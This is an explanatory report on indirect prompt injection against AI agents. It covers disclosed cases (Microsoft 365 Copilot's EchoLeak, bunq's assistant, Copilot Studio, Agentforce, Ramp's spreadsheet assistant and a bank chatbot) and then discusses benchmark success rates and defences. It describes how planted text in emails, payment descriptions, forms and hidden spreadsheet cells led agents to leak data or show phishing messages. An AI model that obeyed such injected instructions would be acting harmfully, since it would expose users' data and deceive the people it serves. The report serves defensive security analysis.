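EchoLeak was a "zero-click" flaw because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link, although they did have to use Copilot. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Copilot scanned emails in the background, but Ravia describes it as retrieving the email in response to a question. Reddy and Gujral (2025) agree with Ravia in their academic case study, *EchoLeak*. The attack could take anything in Copilot's context at that moment, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had retrieved, so the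 data exposed depended partly on what the employee had asked.

Willison called EchoLeak an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In the version he described, the victim had to click a link.

Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April 2025, found related problems in May and finished the repair on its servers that month. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was a very long time to fix a flaw of this kind. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to find and brief the right teams at Microsoft.

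Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected and did not need to act. Ravia also knew of no affected customers. On 14 June CISA recorded exploitation of the flaw as "none", according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the flaw's public record.

### What the severity scores measure

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3, which counts as critical. Its score in the US government's vulnerability database is 7.5, which counts as high. Both scores reflect an attack that was easy to carry out, since it worked over the internet and needed no account or action by the user. The scores differ because Microsoft judged that the attack reached beyond Copilot into other systems and could alter some data, while the government score includes only one effect, the loss of confidential information.

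*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives both scores and adds that Microsoft knew of no exploitation against customers. EchoLeak could score 9.3 without any known victims because the scores describe how easy an attack is and how much harm it could do, not how much it has done.

GCVE also displays an automated forecast from November 2026, which put the chance that somebody would try to exploit EchoLeak in the next 30 days at about 7%, higher than for 94% of other flaws. Someone could still have sent the email, but Microsoft had removed the flaw from its servers about 18 months earlier.

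### bunq: a payment of two cents

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a similar attack on the assistant of bunq, a European online bank with more than 20 million customers. The attacker sends a customer €0.02 and writes instructions for the assistant in the payment's description. When the customer later asks about recent transactions, the assistant retrieves the description along with the other transaction data. In the test, it then showed the customer a phishing message that looked like the bank's request to log in again.

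The message appeared inside the bank's app and could mention real transactions. A customer who might delete an email asking them to confirm their bank login would have much less reason to distrust the same request in the app.

The assistant could read the customer's transactions and other personal details and write messages to the customer. Vissers and Van hamme do not report that it moved money, changed an account or sent data to the attacker. A thief would still have needed the customer to believe the message and give away their login details. An assistant that could also make payments would be more dangerous, because the injected text might then trigger a payment without deceiving the customer.

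bunq's filter caught a crude injection with high confidence but missed one that resembled an ordinary payment description. Vissers and Van hamme discussed several remedies with the bank, including giving the assistant fewer transaction details and restricting the links it could show. They then checked with bunq that its changes had solved the problem. They do not say when they reported the flaw or how long the repair took, and they mention no attack on a customer.

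It is also unclear how many people used the vulnerable version. In December 2025, bunq announced an upgrade to its assistant, Finn, and said that Finn had answered millions of questions since launch (bunq, 2025). But Vissers and Van hamme do not name Finn or say when they ran their tests.

Their company, Blue41, sells monitoring for AI agents. An undated version of the article on its website refers only to "a leading European bank" and gives the payment as €0.01 in a caption but €0.02 in the text. Someone collecting cases could easily count the two versions as attacks on different banks.

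### Forms, spreadsheets and another bank

In April 2026 the company Capsule Security published attacks on two platforms for building agents, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. Both attacks began with a form that a stranger could fill in. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that text in a SharePoint form could make a Copilot Studio agent send customer data to the attacker's email address. In Agentforce, text in a public form for potential customers could make the agent email out details that other people had submitted. CSO Online (2026) lists personal information and customer records among the data at risk.

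According to the website Claw Times, Capsule reported the Copilot Studio flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft repaired it 52 days later, on 15 January 2026. Microsoft published a notice on 22 January, and stack.watch's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces it. Claw Times also reports that the repair did not fully prevent leaks, but this needs confirmation because Security Boulevard describes both flaws as patched and Claw Times misstates how long ago the January repair was made.

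Salesforce said that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that agents would now ask for human confirmation by default before taking actions by email. The quoted wording is narrow, and Salesforce had already fixed a flaw that allowed an attack through the same kind of form. The Hacker News (2025) had reported in September that Noma, another security company, could make Agentforce leak data by putting instructions in the form's description field.

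A stranger's text can also reach an agent in a file that the user imports. PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes such an attack on a spreadsheet assistant made by Ramp, a financial software company. A user with a confidential financial model imports industry statistics from elsewhere and asks the assistant to compare the two. The statistics contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to insert a formula that sends the confidential figures out in the web address of an image, as in EchoLeak.

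Ramp's assistant inserted the formula without asking the user. PromptArmor reported this on 19 February 2026 and wrote twice more before Ramp replied on 14 March. Ramp said the report had arrived while the company was changing disclosure programmes. It fixed the flaw on 16 March, 25 days after the first report.

PromptArmor had found almost the same flaw in Anthropic's Claude for Excel. That product did ask for approval, but the request did not show the formula, so a user could unknowingly approve the theft. Anthropic added a red warning that displays the whole formula.

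Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) reports a flaw that researchers found in July in the chatbot of their own business bank, which they do not name. The chatbot's replies could contain web code that the customer's browser would run, so an attacker who got code into a reply could act as the logged-in customer. The researchers tried to get code into a reply through white text in an invoice that the customer uploads and, separately, through the references on two payments of one cent each.

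Payment references cannot contain some of the characters that such code needs, so the researchers used substitutes and told the model to convert them back. In their recorded demonstration, they also repeated some of the instructions in their own question to the chatbot, to avoid sending too many suspicious payments through a live bank. The demonstration therefore doesn't fully prove that the payments alone would have been enough.

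The test code retrieved only the researchers' own email address, but they believed a real attacker could have done anything the customer could, and that only the bank's additional identity checks could have stopped the attacker from emptying the account. Unlike the attack on bunq, this one required the attacker to write a program. Two days after the report, the bank applied a dependable, conventional fix by making the chatbot's replies display code as plain text, although injected text could presumably still influence what the chatbot wrote.

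| Product | What was at risk | Time from report to repair | Known exploitation | CVE number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Emails, files and chats in the context | About 4 to 5 months | None, according to Microsoft | Yes |
| bunq's assistant | Login details, if the customer believed the message | Not published | None reported | None given |
| Copilot Studio | Customer data | 52 days | None reported | Yes |
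| Agentforce | Records of potential customers | Not published | None reported | No |
| Ramp's spreadsheet assistant | A confidential financial model | 25 days | None reported | None given |
| Unnamed bank's chatbot | The customer's banking session | 2 days | None reported | None given |

The repair times understate how long customers were exposed, because each product was vulnerable for some time before anyone reported it.

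### What a successful demonstration proves

A demonstration proves that an attacker's text could cause a harmful action in the product. The model followed the injected instructions at least once, the agent had the necessary permission, and none of the maker's checks stopped it. That is stronger evidence of danger than a hidden website command that no agent is known to have followed. But it does not show that a criminal used the flaw or that a customer lost anything.

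Demonstrations also give little idea of how often attacks would succeed, because researchers can revise an attack until it works and rarely publish the ones that fail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports a 100% success rate for ShadowLeak, an email attack on ChatGPT's research agent. That rate comes from repeated tests of a finished attack, so it does not measure how many ordinary hostile emails would succeed.

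Gruss and his colleagues spent about three months learning how Copilot worked, while the Positive Security researchers ran harmless code within two minutes of opening the bank's chatbot. Criminals would probably find the bank's flaw much sooner than Copilot's, though they would need a business account to look for it.

The absence of known victims is only moderately reassuring, because these leaks can be hard to detect. ShadowLeak sent stolen data from the research agent's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's security software might have recorded nothing. EchoLeak could send data through a Microsoft service and kept Copilot from mentioning the malicious email in its answer. Often only the product's maker has the records that could reveal a theft.

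Microsoft's statement is somewhat credible because the company ran the service and knew what to look for. But Microsoft also had an interest in reassuring customers, and it did not explain in its statement to Goldman how it had checked. The evidence for bunq and Ramp is even weaker. The researchers who found those flaws report no exploitation, but they had no access to other customers' records.

### How demonstrations become "incidents"

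The OECD's incident monitor lists the attacks on Copilot Studio and Agentforce as an incident. Its entry, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, includes an AI-generated explanation that the flaws "were exploited in practice" and caused actual harm. However, it names no victim, and Security Boulevard writes only that the flaws "could have allowed" attackers to leak data.

Technical language causes part of the confusion. To security researchers, an "exploit" is a working method of using a flaw, even if they have only tried it on themselves. They usually say "in the wild" when they mean that criminals have used it. When researchers write that they "exploited" a product and "exfiltrated" data, a journalist or classifier may understandably mistake their test for a theft.

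"Real-world" is similarly ambiguous, because it can describe the product or the attack. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind and contrast it with a past without confirmed breaches. But they also report that there was no evidence of exploitation in the wild and that disclosure had prevented harm, so by their account EchoLeak affected a real product but was not a real breach.

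Databases can also introduce errors when they convert an article into fields. Rankiteo's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* classifies EchoLeak as a vulnerability, but its rating explanation describes an attack with "customers data leaks". The entry also links to a risk report on Aim Security, the company that found the flaw.

Some publishers deliberately include demonstrations in their incident lists. PointGuard AI's *Copilot Studio Leak* calls the repaired flaw an incident and uses it to argue that companies should treat such platforms as critical infrastructure. A list with such entries, like OWASP's incident count, does not show how many victims there were.

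### Repairs that leave no public record

The public record also omits many flaws. The terms of a company's bug bounty programme may restrict what researchers can publish. If the company can fix the flaw on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, which removes the most practical reason for a public notice.

Microsoft registered EchoLeak in the CVE catalogue, but the record gives a dash instead of an affected version and labels it a flaw in a hosted service. Of the six flaws in the table, only the two in Microsoft's products have a known CVE number, so a search of the catalogue would miss the other four, which involve two banks as well as Ramp and Agentforce.

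Published accounts can leave out important details. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that OpenAI fixed a flaw in ChatGPT's connections to email and other services on 16 December 2025. Radware, which found the flaw, said OpenAI had not explained how it fixed it. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* describes a flaw in a large retailer's AI shopping assistant without naming the retailer, so its customers cannot tell whether they were exposed. The researchers said they had accessed no user data outside their own test session.

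Sometimes researchers and vendors fail to coordinate, and the researchers publish first. On 8 May 2026, PromptArmor told OpenAI about a flaw in ChatGPT for Google Sheets that an attacker could use to display a phishing window. PromptArmor sent several more messages but received only an automated reply, and it published its findings so that companies could decide whether to block the tool. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that Grok was still leaking user data in August through a flaw that xAI had known about since June.

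Because of these gaps, nobody can count these flaws in products or compare makers fairly. But unrecorded repairs do not imply that thefts also went unrecorded, since criminals may never have found the flaws.

### Who decides how serious a flaw is

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a higher severity score than the government did, so makers do not always play flaws down. But the Agentforce flaw received no CVE number, although CSO Online reports that it was described as critical. Salesforce also presented its repair as a fix for one specific scenario.

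The business bank in Positive Security's case first replied that the flaw affected only the user's own session and that nobody could use it against other customers. This was wrong because a stranger could supply the malicious text in an invoice or payment reference, so the victim didn't have to type it. The bank accepted this after the researchers explained it.

A user's settings can also change how severe a flaw is. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports a flaw in Claude for Chrome that let another browser extension fake a click and make Claude read the user's email. Manifold Security rated the flaw high by default, but critical for users who had let Claude act without asking. The attacker used a program rather than injected text, but the same setting would matter in an injection.

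Many researchers who find these flaws have a commercial interest in a high severity rating. Ravia's report on EchoLeak recommends Aim's own protection and states that, as far as its researchers know, no setting available to customers could have stopped the attack. Blue41 concludes that filters are not enough and offers monitoring. PromptArmor sells a service that tracks AI risks in other companies' products. Rein Security, which tested the shop's assistant, had set out to show that products inspecting only a model's inputs and outputs are insufficient.

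Microsoft and Ramp confirmed that they had fixed the flaws reported to them, which independently supports the main claim in each case. For bunq, the public evidence comes from Blue41. The bank could strengthen it by publishing when the flaw appeared, when it was fixed and whether any other payment descriptions contained similar instructions.

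## How often agents obey injected text in controlled tests

In controlled tests, researchers count failed attacks as well as successful ones, so they can estimate how often agents obey injected text, which a demonstration cannot show. Published success rates for attacks on recent models range from 0% to over 90%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers designed the tests.

### How a test works

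A test needs a task for the agent, a place where hostile text appears, a goal for the attacker and a rule for deciding whether the attack succeeded. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* gives a simple example, with an agent that can read and send email:

1. In an invented conversation, the user mentions private information, such as a passport number, and later asks for a summary of the latest email.
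2. The attacker has written that email.
3. The attacker wants the agent to send the private information to an outside address.
4. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the information. It fails if the agent only writes the summary.

Google tests its hostile emails on many different conversations. The attacker cannot see these conversations, so the text has to work no matter what private information the user mentioned.

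A good test also records whether the agent finished the user's task, because an agent that does nothing will never obey an attacker. The AI company Reflection reports in *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra obeyed a planted message in 4.6% of trials in one test, but finished only 21.7% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

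Reflection published its report in November 2026 to accompany Beam, its first open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. To compare Beam with ten other models, Reflection planted one fixed message in the results of the agents' tools. The message posed as the user and asked the agent to carry out the attacker's goal first, such as forwarding a security code to a stranger. Beam did so in 3.1% of 949 trials on one set of tasks and 3.6% of 560 trials on another. The other models' rates ranged from 0.0% to 45.4%.

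A fixed attack makes models easy to compare because they all receive the same text. But developers can train a model to resist a well-known text, and real attackers can write a different one. Reflection warns that its results do not measure resistance to attackers who adapt, and that a rate of 0% means only that no successes were observed in these trials. Even for this one message, no successes in 560 trials would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%, at 95% confidence.

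An adaptive attacker revises the injected text after seeing how the model responds, and Google has automated this process. One of its methods starts with a plain request to email the private information to the attacker. If the model refuses, the software adds random fragments to the end of the request, keeps those that make success more likely, and repeats this until the attack works. This method needs the model's internal probabilities, which an outsider usually can't see. Another method needs only the text of the model's replies to rewrite the email.

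### One attempt or a hundred

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and runs public hacking competitions. The measured success rate rose much more slowly than the formula predicts:

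| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

One likely reason is that some tasks are easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of success per attempt on ten tasks and no chance on 90 others. The average is still 1% per attempt. After 100 attempts on each task, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded on all ten weak tasks and none of the rest, so the overall rate is 10% instead of the 63% expected if every task had a 1% chance per attempt.

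Attempts with similar wording also tend to fail together, since a model that detects a trick will often detect the same trick reworded. But attackers can use each failure to improve the next attempt. The formula can therefore give a result that is too high or too low, and a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

In a spring 2025 competition, about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts against 22 models succeeded, or about 3.4% (Gray Swan, 2025). *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou) gives a success rate of 100%, apparently for the same competition. Both figures can be right if the first counts attempts and the second counts agents that eventually failed against at least one attack.

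### The latest results from developers

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 against prompt injection for the model's system card, the safety document it published with the model in July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the results on Gray Swan's benchmark. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

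No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injections OpenAI's models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The share that succeeded therefore fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the same 3.77% figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

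OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and used the same approach to train Astra to resist injections, so part of the improvement may be limited to attacks like those in its training. Gray Swan's test is a better check because its attacks came from public competitions. On 1,810 of them, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Allowing more attempts explains only part of the difference between 0.21% and 8.5%, since 15 independent attempts at 0.21% each would give about a 3% chance of at least one success.

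Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026, which iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes. It also gives success rates within 15 attacks:

| Model | Where the figure was published | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's system card, July 2026 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic's system card, July 2026 | 20.0% |
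| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's system card, September 2026 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's system card, September 2026 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker, December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker, December 2026 | 94.3% |

Opus 5 looks about four times as resistant as Astra, but Sol's results differ between the two tests, so the tests were probably not equally hard. Scaling Astra's rate by the ratio between Sol's results would lower it to about 6%. This correction is crude, but it suggests that Opus 5 would still be more resistant.

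The tracker also gives reason to distrust low failure rates measured with a single fixed message. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro failed 64.7% of the time. In Reflection's test, the closely related Kimi K3 obeyed the planted message in no more than 0.2% of trials. The two are different versions, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a change of version seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

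Even the ranking of models can depend on the test. In OpenAI's own tests of the three versions of GPT-5.6, Sol was the easiest to mislead, at 3.77%, compared with 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Sol was the most resistant of the three.

Sol did far worse in a test that OpenAI had repeatedly revised to provoke bad behaviour. The agent had a browsing task and could reach a simulated message board that already contained instructions to reveal private information or approve improper access. Sol followed such instructions 52% of the time, whereas Astra used the board in 27% of trials but never followed the instructions. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. Models obeyed hidden instructions from real web pages in only 1.6% of the 5,200 trials that Khodayari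 and colleagues ran.

### Gray Swan's test of Beam

Reflection also commissioned Gray Swan to test Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that makes up to 200 attempts per scenario. Gray Swan collected 85 records of coding agents and personal assistants at work, each with a place where an outsider could realistically have added text of any length. Gray Swan inserted an injection there, replayed each record from that place, and counted the attack as successful if Beam carried out the attacker's goal in its next turn.

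Reflection describes the combined results for injection and three other kinds of attack. Single attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could find a working attack in most scenarios. The success rate per attempt therefore understates the risk from a persistent attacker.

Reflection cautions that replaying a record on a different model can produce unexpected behaviour, because the model has to continue work it did not begin. It also notes that Gray Swan trained the injection attacker against Claude models, so the attacker may have learned tricks that work better on them than on Beam. A comparison could therefore make Beam look safer than it is.

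### A competition with 464 attackers

People often find attacks that automated tools miss. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition that Gray Swan ran with leading AI companies and British and American government institutes. NIST, whose AI centre took part, values such competitions as a way to test how well systems withstand attacks.

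The organisers built 41 scenarios involving tools, programming and the use of a screen and mouse. In one, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email. The attacker has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The attack succeeds only if the assistant's reply also gives the user no sign that anything went wrong.

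The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, whose names the organisers disguised. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). More capable models were not reliably safer. Some attack strategies worked on several families of models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

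Participants could see the agent's response before asking for a verdict, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts for judging. The success rate among submitted attempts is 12.8%. Both figures are correct, but the lower one includes attempts that participants had abandoned.

Participants also knew more than most attackers would, because they could read the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, and caution against using them to estimate how often real attacks happen.

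This is a reasonable warning, but a skilled attacker could still exceed the competition rate. That rate includes beginners' attempts and early drafts, and attacks that worked but did not stay hidden usually counted as failures. Gray Swan's strong attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on 4.7% of first attempts, nine times the model's rate in the competition. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts until the competition ended, so participants did not seem to be running out of ideas.

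### What tests show about the defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) changed how researchers judge defences. According to Dziemian and colleagues, its main lesson is that adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, can easily get past defences that had reported a 0% attack success rate. The developers of those defences had mostly tested them on existing attacks.

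#### Training the model

Developers generate injections, keep those that work and train the model to ignore them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker the company built for this because human testers could not find enough weaknesses. This training probably explains much of the recent improvement, but training on more attacks does not always make a model more resistant.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran two automated attackers against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks chosen because simple attacks worked on them.

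The copy trained on the larger collection obeyed the attacker more often, in 19 of the 40 tasks at worst, compared with 11 for the other copy. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the researchers saw the same pattern in three of their four set-ups. They attribute it at least partly to repetition, because an automated attacker that finds a successful trick tends to reword it thousands of times. The model then learns to resist a few tricks very well but may remain vulnerable to others.

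The researchers' method, PIPETTE, rewards the attacker for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. Existing attacks succeeded against the trained agent in fewer than 0.5% of attempts on average. Adaptive attackers with about 250 tries still succeeded on up to four of the 40 weak tasks (10%). That is much better than the published defences that failed under adaptive attack, though the researchers tested their own defence.

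#### Filters and other safeguards around the model

A filter that blocks whatever looks like an injection can also remove information the agent needs. In the same study, a filter called PromptGuard stopped slightly more attempts than PIPETTE under one kind of attack, but the agent using it finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks. If Maria's caterer adds a suspicious line to the menu, a filter that discards the whole email protects her mailbox but also removes the menu she needs.

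Anthropic publishes results for its models with and without safeguards, but the figures combine all the safeguards, so readers can't tell how much a filter contributes. In tests of its browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The original safeguards barely lowered the attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, from 8.0% for the model alone to 7.6%, while improved safeguards lowered it to 1.4%.

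Safeguards reduced the success rate of injections much more in a test of Opus 4.8 than in a harder test of the earlier Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that they cut the success rate per attempt against Opus 4.8 in a browser from 31.5% to 0.5%. For an attacker with 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, it reports success rates of 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed.

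#### A warning in the developer's instructions

Reflection added a short policy to the developer's instructions in the software that runs Beam, telling the agent to treat tool results as data and to take instructions only from the user. With this policy, the fixed message's success rate against Beam fell from 3.1% to 0.3% on one set of tasks and from 3.6% to 0.0% on the other, and Beam finished about as many tasks as before.

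A similar warning failed completely when Riley Goodside tried it on GPT-3 in 2022, so recent models respond better to such policies. Some still obeyed often, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed the message in 11.6% of trials on one set even with the policy. Reflection's test also cannot show what would happen if an attacker wrote text with the policy in mind.

#### Asking the user

The harness can stop the agent for confirmation before every payment, whatever the model has read, or the developer can tell the model when to ask for permission. OpenAI tested the second method in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. With a confirmation policy, Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. Astra's rate of data leaks hardly changed, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

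These tests measured unintended outcomes in general, so they do not show how well the policy would work against injections. They also leave out the user, who may approve a dangerous request without reading it, or may not see the important detail, as happened with Claude for Excel.

Some products now replace the user's approval with an automatic check, as Claude Code has done by default since mid-August 2026. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each and recorded a success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger then got his archive attack to work against Claude Code in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of trials. His attack was not strictly prompt injection, and the firm's result covered only its own scenarios.

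#### Restricting what the agent can do

Ordinary software can also limit what an agent does after it has read untrusted text. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists user confirmation, web address sanitization and rules on which tools an agent may use in sequence. For Maria, such a rule might stop the assistant from emailing a new address in any session where it has read an outside message.

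According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft has developed FIDES, a design that uses information flow control to prevent indirect injection. Systems of this type track where each piece of information came from and apply fixed rules to what the agent may do with it, so the attacker's wording does not affect any action that a rule covers.

For a buyer, the compliance rate is a poor measure of this kind of defence, since the model may obey the text and still be unable to act on it. A useful test would look for harmful actions that the rules don't cover and count how many ordinary tasks they prevent. Google runs simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other products with each defence on and off, but Gavish gives no success rates. The public evidence for these designs therefore comes more from how they work than from large tests, although fixed rules did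 better than language model judges in the small *Proof-Gated Signing* test of wallet agents.

### Progress on a problem that may remain

OpenAI calls Astra its most robust model to date against prompt injection. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says Opus 5 is nearly immune in Anthropic's own software, and OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Gavish likewise writes that a company cannot solve prompt injection once and move on. Anthropic has said that a 1% attack success rate is still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent is immune.

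Opus 5 obeyed injected text less often than Opus 4.8, and Astra less often than Sol, on the same benchmark under the same conditions, so the improvement is hard to dismiss. But a lower rate doesn't guarantee that a model will resist the next attack, and the model still receives instructions and data as one sequence. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time, but attackers are changing their methods too. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told reporters in December 2026 that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

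### Why a test rate is not an incident rate

Every trial in a test contains an attack, but most of what an agent reads at work is harmless. As TechRepublic notes, OpenAI's percentages do not give the probability of a breach in real use. Expected loss also depends on how many injected texts agents read, which can matter as much as the compliance rate.

Two companies that use the same model see the same test result in the developer's system card, but they can expect very different numbers of obeyed injections. Suppose the model obeys 0.2% of the injections it reads. If one company's agent receives ten injections a year, the company can expect 0.02 obeyed injections a year, or one every 50 years. If a determined attacker sends the other company's agent 1,000 injections in a year, that company can expect the agent to obey two of them.

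A rate that looks negligible to one company can also matter to the model's developer. If a million companies run agents like the first one, the model will obey about 20,000 injections a year. Many of those would do no harm, because the agent would lack the necessary permission or a check would stop it. The test does not measure how many, and the attacker in it usually has a clear goal that the agent has the tools to carry out.

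Tests can also make agents look safer than they are, because a fixed benchmark can't include attacks invented after it was written. Real attackers can change their text at any time. For example, the operators of the fake licence site that Zscaler studied can rewrite the page whenever they like.
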